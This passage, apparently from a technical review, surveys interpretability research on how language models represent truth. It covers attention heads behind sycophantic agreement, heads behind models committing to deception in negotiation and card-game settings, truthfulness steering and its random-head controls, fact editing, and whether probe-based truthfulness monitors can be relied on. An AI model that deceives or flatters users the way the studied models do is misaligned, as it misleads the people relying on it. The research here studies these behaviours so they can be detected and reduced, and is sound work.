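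*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) later found the same reversal in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It computed the mean-difference direction for true and false statements separately under honest and lying prompts. The two directions are nearly parallel in the early layers, start to separate around layer 9 of 32, and end up nearly opposite. The same happens when a prompt tells the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion. The direction for left and right also reverses when the model has to describe an object's position from another person's point of view, a task unrelated to truth. The reversal may therefore be a general way of transforming an answer to fit the task.

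Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual heads in the honest run with their average outputs in lying runs. Patching a few heads in the middle layers shifted the answers and rotated the truth direction, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lying.

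If the lying runs contain as many true statements as false ones, st averages to zero but s remains −1. These heads' average output could then carry the instruction but not the answer to any particular statement. This suggests that the heads deliver the instruction and later components reverse the truth value.

### Heads that react to a mistaken user

Models also give false answers without being told to lie, for example when they agree with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for the attention heads involved. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In a second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this task factual lying, although nothing in it tells the model to lie.

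For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differs between wrong and correct claims:

score = ‖W (v_wrong − v_correct)‖.

Here v is the head's average internal output at the last token of the prompt, and W is the matrix that converts it into what the head adds to the residual stream. The score measures the size of the difference but not whether later computation depends on it, so the ranking is more like a probe than an intervention.

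Pandey compared the scores with the effects of patching single heads in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.61, so the scores account for about 17 to 37 percent of the variation in patching effects. The scores are useful for choosing candidate heads but can't replace patching.

When heads are ranked by score, the top heads for the two tasks overlap heavily. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 are the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranges from 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67. When heads are ranked by patching instead, the tasks share 10 of the top 15 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The score-based ranking gave 21 shared heads out of 32 in that model, so it may overstate how much of the mechanism the two tasks share.

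The causal evidence for sharing is strongest in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. Pandey used path patching on both, which changes what one component receives from another without changing its other inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of patching 275 connections between components correlate at 0.993 between the two tasks.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with mistaken users 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. Its accuracy on true and false statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. The model therefore depends on these heads to resist mistaken users but doesn't need them to recognise false statements, even though a probe can read a signal from them that a claim is wrong.

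Path patching shows that the heads can still influence a model's judgment of whether a statement is true, and redundancy or a coarse measure such as accuracy could hide their contribution. The results for two other models add little. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent in Qwen3-8B, but it was already at chance and so could not meaningfully fall. In Qwen2.5-32B it fell only from 68.5 to 67.5 percent.

Sycophancy scores could also rise for a reason unrelated to truth. The measure covers only cases in which the user is wrong, so a model that became more inclined to say "yes" to anything would score as more sycophantic. The shared direction in Gemma-2-2B does favour words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. Having the user ask "Am I wrong?" would help separate the explanations, as would reversing the question in Yu and colleagues' yes/no experiments.

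Pandey compared the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices have the same size. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads moved the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. In Mistral-7B the figures were 0.45 and 0.31, a much smaller gap. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points, so in that model they seem to support agreement rather than resist it. Even a high overlap therefore doesn't show whether the heads increase or reduce sycophancy.

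In the largest models on which Pandey tested whether the shared heads are necessary, the test did not show that they are. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 points, no more than could be expected by chance. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. Other interventions do have an effect at this size. Copying the shared heads' outputs from runs with a correct claim closed 13.1 percent of the gap between the two kinds of run, compared with 0.7 percent for random heads. Most of the gap still remains when only these heads change.

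Pandey attributes a similar null result in the updated version of the model, Llama-3.3-70B, to its low starting rate of sycophancy, 3.5 percent. That explanation is weak, because a low rate leaves room for an increase like the one in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream did raise Llama-3.3-70B's rate by 27 points.

The two versions of Llama also show that the readable signal reveals little about behaviour. They share the same base model and differ only in their later training, which cut sycophancy from 39 to 3.5 percent. Yet the two tasks shared 51 of their top 72 heads in the less sycophantic version, compared with 57 in the other. Pandey then trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, and sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent. A probe trained on the sycophancy task and tested on false statements scored an AUROC of 0.844 before this training and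 0.836 after it. A monitor that detects when the user is wrong would therefore work about equally well on both versions of Mistral, but it couldn't be used to predict which one will agree with the user.

Two tasks can use the same heads to carry different information, so the location of the heads is weak evidence of what they carry. When users state an opinion with no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads rank highly in the five models Pandey tested. But the direction that separates agreement from disagreement is nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had only small effects on opinions, and the sign of these effects varied between models.

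### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Pandey's sycophancy prompts always contain an opinion and differ only in whether it is correct. A head that records the user's opinion, whether or not it is correct, may therefore have a similar average output in both cases and get a low score. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* and say that Pandey's heads "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion".

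They used three versions of each multiple-choice question. The first has no opinion, and the model gives the correct answer, say D. The second adds a user's belief that the answer is B, and the model switches to B. The third has no opinion but swaps the letters B and D, so B is now correct. The output changes from D to B in both altered versions. A head that matters in both probably helps produce the answer letter, while one that matters only in the version with the user's opinion may carry that opinion.

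In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of head are in different layers. When Chen and colleagues patched the last token from the first version into the second, the original answer began to return at around layer 12, but for the version with swapped letters it returned only from layer 17. Several heads before layer 17 have a strong effect only when the user gives an opinion, and probes on these heads can detect which answer the user prefers but not which answer is correct. Ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal is spread over more heads.

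Ablation lowered sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B in one study and raised it in Gemma-2-2B in the other. These results could both hold if some heads carry the user's preferred answer, so that removing them would lower sycophancy, and others signal that the user is wrong, so that removing them would raise it. Pandey's patching found only 3 shared heads out of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, as we would expect if sycophancy in that model depends mostly on heads that carry the user's preferred answer.

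Which heads are involved also depends on how the user applies pressure. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads stay the same when the user describes the preferred answer without naming it, or states it only after the model has answered correctly. Only four of the ten remain when the user just asks "Are you sure?" Some of the other heads involved then carry the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A probe that reads the correct answer from such a head may be reading the input to the mechanism that suppresses it.

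The opinion heads that override a model's own answer may belong to a general mechanism for taking in new information, which gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, removed a small set of weights that supports sycophancy in open models. This also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

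### When a model commits to deceiving

Models can also deceive when no prompt tells them to lie and no user states a mistaken belief. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) tested four reasoning models in five situations where deception gives an advantage, including a card game called Bluff, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. The researchers generated 50 continuations from each of several points between sentences in a model's written reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. They treated a sentence as the point where the model committed to deceiving if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

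They used a gradient estimate to select heads on Bluff, then tested them by actual patching. While the model processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. The selected sets contained 0.8 to 8.3 percent of a model's heads. Patching them reduced the deceptive sentence's average per-token probability by 45.5 to 75.4 percent on new Bluff examples and by 30.7 to 77.3 percent in the other situations.

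Four controls test whether the choice of heads and the honest source matter. On Bluff, patching random heads reduced the probability by 2.5 to 27.9 percent, and patching random heads from the same layers reduced it by 3.8 to 25.2 percent. The most demanding control patches the selected heads with outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences. This still reduced the probability by 32.5 percent in R1-Distill Qwen-7B, compared with 57.6 percent for honest outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reductions were 67.1 percent for deceptive outputs and 75.4 percent for honest ones, so most of the effect there came from disrupting the sentence rather than from the honesty of the replacement.

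In the last control, Merrill and Srivastava added a direction pointing towards deception at the selected heads. If the heads simply controlled deception, this should not make a deceptive sentence less likely. Adding the direction had little effect in most models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it halved the probability of a deceptive sentence outside Bluff.

All these figures measure the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can deceive with different wording. Merrill and Srivastava therefore steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B towards honesty at the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the reasoning that preceded the commitment. The share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent, a much smaller drop than the patching results suggest.

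## Truthful attention heads and the random-head test

Merrill and Srivastava picked their heads by estimated effect on the output. A simpler method picks the heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then pushes those outputs towards the true side. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made language models more truthful this way in *Inference-Time Intervention*. A later experiment got similar improvements from random heads, so the 2023 result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that truthfulness sits in a few dozen heads.

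### Choosing heads by probe accuracy

Li and colleagues probed all 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. Each question comes with several true and false answers. For each of 5,918 question-answer pairs, they saved every head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers. They then trained a separate probe on each head's outputs. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, was 83.3 percent accurate on held-back pairs. A single probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4 percent.

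They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and shifted the outputs of the top K while the model wrote its answers. Leaving out the MLP, the residual stream x after the layer becomes

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h (o_h + α σ_h θ_h).

Here o_h is the output of head h, and the matrix Q_h converts it into what the head adds to the stream. The vector θ_h is the head's truthful direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. For heads outside the top K, θ_h is zero. Li and colleagues took θ_h from the mean difference, which worked better than the probe's weight vector. The mean difference later worked better in LLaMA-2 too.

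After trying a range of settings, they chose K = 48 and α = 15, which shifts the output of each of the 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every generated token. This shift is very large, because if the outputs are roughly normally distributed, true and false answers are on average at most about two standard deviations apart even in the best head, where probe accuracy is 83.3 percent.

The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by always replying "I have no comment". On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. On LLaMA-7B, with α = 20, it raised the score from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. Shifting the selected heads in random directions had almost no effect (31.2 percent), and shifting all 1,024 heads in their truthful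 directions raised the score to only 35.4 percent.

Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seems "to play an outsized role" in how the model processes truthfulness, though they made no claims about the mechanism. They tested random directions and all heads, but not random sets of heads, so we can't tell whether the selected heads are special or any 48 heads would have worked as well.

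### Sixteen selected heads against sixteen random ones

Wang and Veitch (2025) added the missing control in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA. The paper also appeared in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Wang and Veitch describe the original method as editing 16 heads, but Li and colleagues used 48. Wang and Veitch therefore edited 1.6 percent of the heads instead of 4.7 percent. *REAL* (2025), which ranks heads by a different score, and *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both use 48 when they follow the original method. Wang and Veitch also changed the probing data by adding an unrelated question after each answer and reading the activations at the end of that question. Neither change makes the comparison between selected and random heads unfair, since both sets contain 16 heads, but the experiment is not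 an exact replication.

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In *RealControlBench*, which tests steering on a range of tasks, Cai and colleagues break ties in probe accuracy by layer and head number, so if more than 48 heads tie for the best score, which of them are selected depends only on their numbering.

Using the original method, Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random heads. They computed truthful directions for the random heads, tried a range of strengths, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. The selected heads scored significantly higher on truth times information (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

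Wang and Veitch point out a flaw in using this comparison as evidence for the selected heads. The same activations determine both which heads to edit and how to edit them. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its estimated mean difference is mostly noise, so the intervention shifts the head in a nearly random direction. Li and colleagues had already found that random directions do almost nothing, even in the selected heads. The random sets may therefore have failed because of the directions used to edit them rather than the choice of heads.

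### Finding the best edit for a given set of heads

A fairer test uses the best edit that can be found for each set of heads. Wang and Veitch searched for these edits with preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair each question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. The training part of TruthfulQA, 60 percent of the questions, gives 6,560 such pairs.
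2. Define a loss that is small when the edited model favors the true answer more than the original model did. If π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's, the loss for one pair is

   [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ)]².

3. Add a small trainable term to each attention layer. If o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the matrix that converts them into the layer's contribution to the stream, and a and b are trainable vectors, the layer's contribution changes from W o to

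   W o + (a · o) W b = W o + (a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h.

4. Set b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set, then adjust a and b to reduce the loss.

The constant τ determines how far training shifts the model towards the true answer. The loss reaches zero when the odds of the true answer against the false one have grown by a factor of e^(1/(2τ)). Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1, where this factor is about 148, to 0.5, where it is about 2.7. Increasing the odds further raises the loss again, which helps to preserve the model's other behaviour.

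The added term has the same form as the original intervention, with b_h in place of the truthful direction. But its strength, a · o, depends on the text the model is processing and can change sign, whereas the original method adds the same vector every time.

The procedure restricts only b, the vector that determines where the edit is written, to the chosen heads. The vector a still takes input from all 32 heads in the layer, so the timing and strength of an edit to one random head may depend on the output of a nearby head with high probe accuracy. An edit to a random head that works well may therefore still be using the model's information about truth.

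### Random heads and single heads

For comparison, Wang and Veitch first trained the edit without restricting it to particular heads. The result came close to a perfect balance of truth and information, far better than the original method. They call this aligning the full model, although it changes only the output matrices of the attention layers.

Editing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing all 1,024, but editing 16 random heads often did equally well. Without the random-head comparison, the first result would have been about the strongest evidence for a location that editing could provide. The same random sets had mostly failed with the original method, so the earlier advantage of the selected heads came largely from the quality of the edits.

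Sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and trained an edit on each one alone. Five matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Five of the 24 sampled heads were each effective alone. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about a fifth of the model's heads, or some 200. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 42 percent, but even 7 percent would mean dozens of heads. Location still matters somewhat, because the other 19 heads fell short. The result shows that a head can be effective without high probe accuracy. Heads with high probe accuracy may still succeed more often, but the test can't rule this out because a random sample of 24 would contain few of them.

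### What remains of the selected heads' advantage

The selected heads kept a small lead on multiple-choice questions, where the experimenter supplies the answers and checks whether the model gives a true one the highest probability. This measure can improve without any change in what the model writes. For example, a model might give the supplied true answer 2 percent probability and the false one 1 percent, which counts as correct, and then write a third answer that is false but more probable. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, and caution that their results aren't rigorous evidence even for that.

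Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, had already found a multiple-choice advantage in three other models. They also trained their edits on preferences, but each edit added the same vector to a head's output whatever the text. They compared random heads, the heads with the best probe accuracy, and heads chosen through a preliminary round of training. In that round, they trained scaling factors for every head's output and kept the heads whose factors changed most. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly.

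| Model | No edit | Original method | Trained edit, random heads | Trained edit, best probe accuracy | Trained edit, heads chosen by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Training the edit matters much more than choosing the heads. Random heads with trained edits beat probe-selected heads with the original, untrained edits by 13 to 26 points. But when both use trained edits, probe-selected heads do better than random heads by 10.5 points in Llama 2-7B, and by 1.5 and 2.2 points in the other two models.

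Probe accuracy is not a reliable way to choose where to edit on other tasks or in other parts of the model. On questions about family relationships, Yin and colleagues got slightly better results from random heads than from probe-selected ones in all three models. When they used probes to choose whole layers instead of heads, TruthfulQA accuracy in Llama 2-13B was 31.5 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for random heads. Concentrating all the edits in a few layers may account for part of that difference.

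These experiments suggest that the choice of heads matters less as the edit becomes more flexible. Random heads usually fail with untrained vectors, do fairly well with trained constant vectors, and often match the selected heads with trained edits that adapt to the text. But the experiments differ in their models and measures, so a direct test would have to compare all three kinds of edit on one model.

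### Installing a behaviour or revealing one

One objection is that optimizing an edit is a small amount of training, which can give a model a behaviour it did not have before. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny the premise of the question, as in "Nothing in particular happens if you walk under a ladder". Optimization could make the model favour denials, which would raise its score on new questions of the same kind without using any truth value inside the model.

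In the first toy model, for example, we could train an addition to layer 4 that writes any value we like into x2. We would then control the answer completely from a layer that neither computes nor uses the truth value.

Real attention heads can influence later layers in a similar way because they all write into the same residual stream. In Alpaca-7B, each head can write into a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. If that subspace were random, its closest match to any given direction would have a cosine of about √(128/4096), or 0.18. A single head can therefore push the stream at least weakly towards almost any direction that later layers respond to, and training can make up for a weak match with a larger push.

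The success of random heads therefore doesn't show that truthfulness has no particular location in the model. The selected heads could still be the ones that carry information about truth when the model runs unedited. But for the same reason, the success of optimized edits at the selected heads isn't evidence for a location either. An edit supports a claim about location only if equally well-tuned edits elsewhere fail, and here they often succeed.

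The original result still supports a weaker claim. Li and colleagues computed their directions from activations, without training them to change the output, so the intervention was less likely to add something new to the model. Like other steering results, their result shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the model relies on the selected heads for ordinary answers.

Ablation would test more directly whether the model uses truth in the 48 selected heads. If removing them made true answers rarer, and removing 48 random heads did not, that would be stronger evidence that it does. A second experiment could apply a trained edit to an early random head while holding the outputs of the later selected heads at their original values. If the edit stopped working, it must have acted through the selected heads.

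Wang and Veitch argue that the strength of evidence needed depends on what the heads will be used for. To steer the model, someone can use any location where steering works. But monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require showing that those heads are the only route to truthful answers, or at least a necessary one, because a change elsewhere could otherwise alter the model's answers undetected.

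### Causal tracing and the editing of stored facts

Li and colleagues chose heads with a probe, which gives only correlational evidence, but a causal method might not have avoided the failure. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that, for stored facts, a causal method can also be a poor guide to where to intervene.

The method, called causal tracing, comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues. It is a form of activation patching in which noise, rather than a second prompt, provides the contrast:

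1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the correct answer. In one example, "Seattle" gets 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and record how much of the probability returns.

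The tracing effect is the normalized indirect effect of the restoration on this probability. The layers with the largest effect are the supposed location of the fact. Averaged over many facts, these are early to middle layers, and Meng and colleagues used this average to choose which layer their editing method, ROME, should change. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

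Facts vary widely around the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found that many seem to be stored elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better at layer 6 for the facts with large tracing effects there.

A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 percent.

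However, ROME's results leave little variation to explain. Its average success is above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. The result is more convincing because it also holds in less extreme conditions, which Hase and colleagues tested with four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

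The link was strongest when Hase and colleagues edited the model to answer correctly despite noise in the prompt, a goal that resembles the tracing procedure. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points when the edit used fine-tuning.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose that layers 16 and 17 each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of Spain as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. An edit at layer 6 that contributes 6 in favour of Sweden leaves Sweden ahead by 2, even though layer 6 held nothing about the university before the edit. Tracing identifies the layers that carry the fact in the original run, but an edit can work at any layer where its contribution outweighs theirs. A correct tracing result may therefore not help in choosing a layer to edit.

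### Does the right location make an edit last?

Later studies tested whether the edit's location affects more than the immediate answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor way to choose where to edit, but argue that finding where the model looks up a fact is a good one. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and took the layers where probe accuracy rises fastest to be the ones where the model looks up the sport. Fine-tuning the MLPs in these layers changed the sport the models gave for an athlete more reliably than editing elsewhere. On multiple-choice versions of the question, models edited in these layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

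Edits to the lookup layers were also harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the original knowledge returned after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Only one of their tasks gave an informative comparison, because on the others the knowledge returned too easily or hardly at all wherever they had edited.

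The result also suggests looking for where probe accuracy rises most steeply, as Guo and colleagues did, rather than where it is highest. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the highest probe accuracy, but accuracy can be high wherever a signal passes through. The steepest rise is closer to where the model produces the information. In the first toy model, choosing the steepest rise would correctly pick layer 2 over layers 3 and 4.

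All these studies infer where a fact is stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, instead chose the location in advance. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10 percent of the vectors that make up the MLPs' outputs to change. They then tried to make the models forget these facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent. Across four methods of forgetting, changing the same vectors had no significant advantage (every p-value was above 0.3). They measured how well each model forgot the chosen facts while keeping others, but did not test whether the forgotten facts could return.

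Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA*. They stored personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, then applied several methods for making the models forget them. In the smaller model, the most effective standard method suppressed email addresses almost as well as an informed method, which was given the locations of those weights. Yet the standard method hardly targeted them. The size and direction of its changes distinguished those weights from others with an AUROC of only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. After further training on other people's details, the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses.

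For phone and driver's license numbers, the two methods resisted this attack equally well. They also use different training objectives, so location alone may not explain the better protection of email addresses. A cleaner comparison would apply the informed method's objective to random weights too, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to recover the information. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary training may not store knowledge in such a confined set of weights, so there may be no single correct location to find.

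Researchers could test truthful heads in a similar way. They would train one edit on the selected heads and another on random heads until both scored equally well on TruthfulQA, then try both on plain true and false statements, on new question formats, and after further training. If only the edit to the selected heads kept working, those heads would have an advantage that the TruthfulQA scores did not show.

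## The best direction and layer for reading compared with the best for steering

When Marks and Tegmark intervened on LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction changed the model's verdicts far more than a logistic regression direction with about the same probe accuracy. That comparison covered only two directions, and their vectors also differed in length. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between a near-optimal probe and the mean difference, setting the strength of each so that all disturbed the model equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading differed from the best one for steering. Other researchers have compared layers in the same way, with more mixed results.

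### From the best probe to the mean difference

How well a probe can separate two classes of statements depends on the spread within each class as well as the distance between their means. Let δ be the mean difference, as before, and let S be the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among statements with the same label. If both classes are Gaussian with the same S, the Fisher discriminant, S⁻¹δ, is the direction with the highest possible AUROC. It gives little weight to directions in which statements with the same label differ a lot. With unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression would find the same direction.

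In practice S has no inverse, because the residual stream has several thousand dimensions and Sadeghi and Becker had only 2,944 answers from which to estimate it for truthfulness. They therefore added a multiple of the identity matrix I:

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ δ, scaled to length 1.

When λ is very large, λI is much larger than S, and w_λ is almost the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the correction for spread grows. They tested 13 values of λ, as well as the mean difference itself, which is the limit of large λ. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because activations are far larger in some models than in others.

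To steer, they added a·‖h‖·w_λ to the residual stream h from the last token of the prompt onwards. At a fixed strength a, one direction might look better than another only because it disturbs the model more. They therefore compared all directions at the same small KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, measured on 200 unrelated sentences. This allows a larger a for directions that hardly affect unrelated text.

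### An example with two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and true statements average 1 higher than false ones on both, so δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, so S has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each part of δ by its variance gives the discriminant, (1, 1/9).

For Gaussian classes the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

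d′ = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ S w)

is the distance between the class averages along w, in standard deviations. The discriminant has a d′ of 1.05 and an AUROC of 0.77. The mean difference has a d′ of 2/√10, or 0.63, and an AUROC of 0.67.

Suppose that later layers use only the second coordinate to compute the verdict. The last column of the table shows how far a push of length 1 moves that coordinate.

| λ | Direction, before scaling | AUROC | Shift of the second coordinate |
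|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, 0.11) | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 5 (equal to τ) | (1, 0.43) | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 50 | (1, 0.86) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The discriminant nearly ignores the second coordinate because that coordinate is a noisy predictor of the label, but later layers may still use it. Even a push 1.5 times as long along the discriminant would move the second coordinate by only 0.17. If later layers used only the first coordinate, the discriminant would instead be the stronger push, with a shift of 0.99 compared with 0.71 for the mean difference. The advantage of the mean difference is that it moves every coordinate in proportion to the average difference between true and false statements, however noisy the coordinate is.

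The two directions differ because a push and a probe weight convert differently when the units change. If we divide the second coordinate by 3, the spread is 1 in both coordinates, and the discriminant and the mean difference are both (1, 1/3). In the original units, values of the second coordinate are three times as large, so a push of 1/3 becomes 1, but a probe weight of 1/3 becomes 1/9 to keep the probe's output the same. The push is therefore (1, 1) and the probe is (1, 1/9).

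Sadeghi and Becker had to treat probes and steering directions differently when they transferred them from one model to another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, then applied the forward map to steering directions and the transpose of the reverse map to probe weights. Transferred truth probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, but probes transferred into Gemma with the rule for steering directions kept only 10 percent. The mean differences for truthfulness, transferred with the correct rule, had 44 to 69 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fit the TruthfulQA texts much less well than neutral text.

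### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker probed and steered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer about 44 percent of the way through the model. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured steering by how much the log-likelihood of the true answer rose relative to that of the most likely false answer.

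The best probes lay near λ = τ in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.97 for truthfulness and up to 0.98 for sentiment. At an equal side effect, steering with the truthfulness direction at λ = τ moved LLaMA's answers only 21 percent as much as steering with the mean difference. The figure was 25 percent for Qwen and 64 percent for Gemma. No direction in the range steered clearly better than the mean difference.

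Gemma's mean difference is an extreme case of a direction that reads poorly but steers well. Its AUROC as a probe is 0.596, little better than guessing, yet it shifted the answers by 0.56, almost as much as Qwen's mean difference (0.60). Choosing directions by AUROC would have excluded it. Much of its length lies along components that don't separate true from false answers or affect which one the model favors.

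Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the answer. The probe directions have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this predicts relative effects of 0.38 in LLaMA and 0.33 in the other two models. The measured effects are 0.21 in LLaMA, 0.25 in the second model and 0.64 in Gemma, where the prediction is about half the measured value. The predicted and measured curves still have similar shapes, with correlations of 0.91 or more across the whole range of λ.

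The results for sentiment were weaker. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured whether steering made words like "great" more likely than words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and directions between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

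Part of this came about because the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only its first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22 to 54 percent as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen.

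Matching the texts for truthfulness had the opposite effect in Gemma. Without the instruction before each question, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. Directions with a larger λ still steered best. So in all six matched comparisons, the best steering direction is closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, but the mean difference does not always steer better than the probe.

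That ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The ordering also held when the researchers rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where a rotation could reach the same side effect. How much worse a probe steers depends on the concept, though. For a direction meant to make models answer "I don't know", the probe worked as well as the mean difference in Gemma and nearly as well in Qwen.

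All the truthfulness results come from directions fitted and tested on the same dataset, TruthfulQA. These results also measure relative likelihoods, so a sizeable effect may not change the answer the model would write.

### Truth stays readable where steering no longer works

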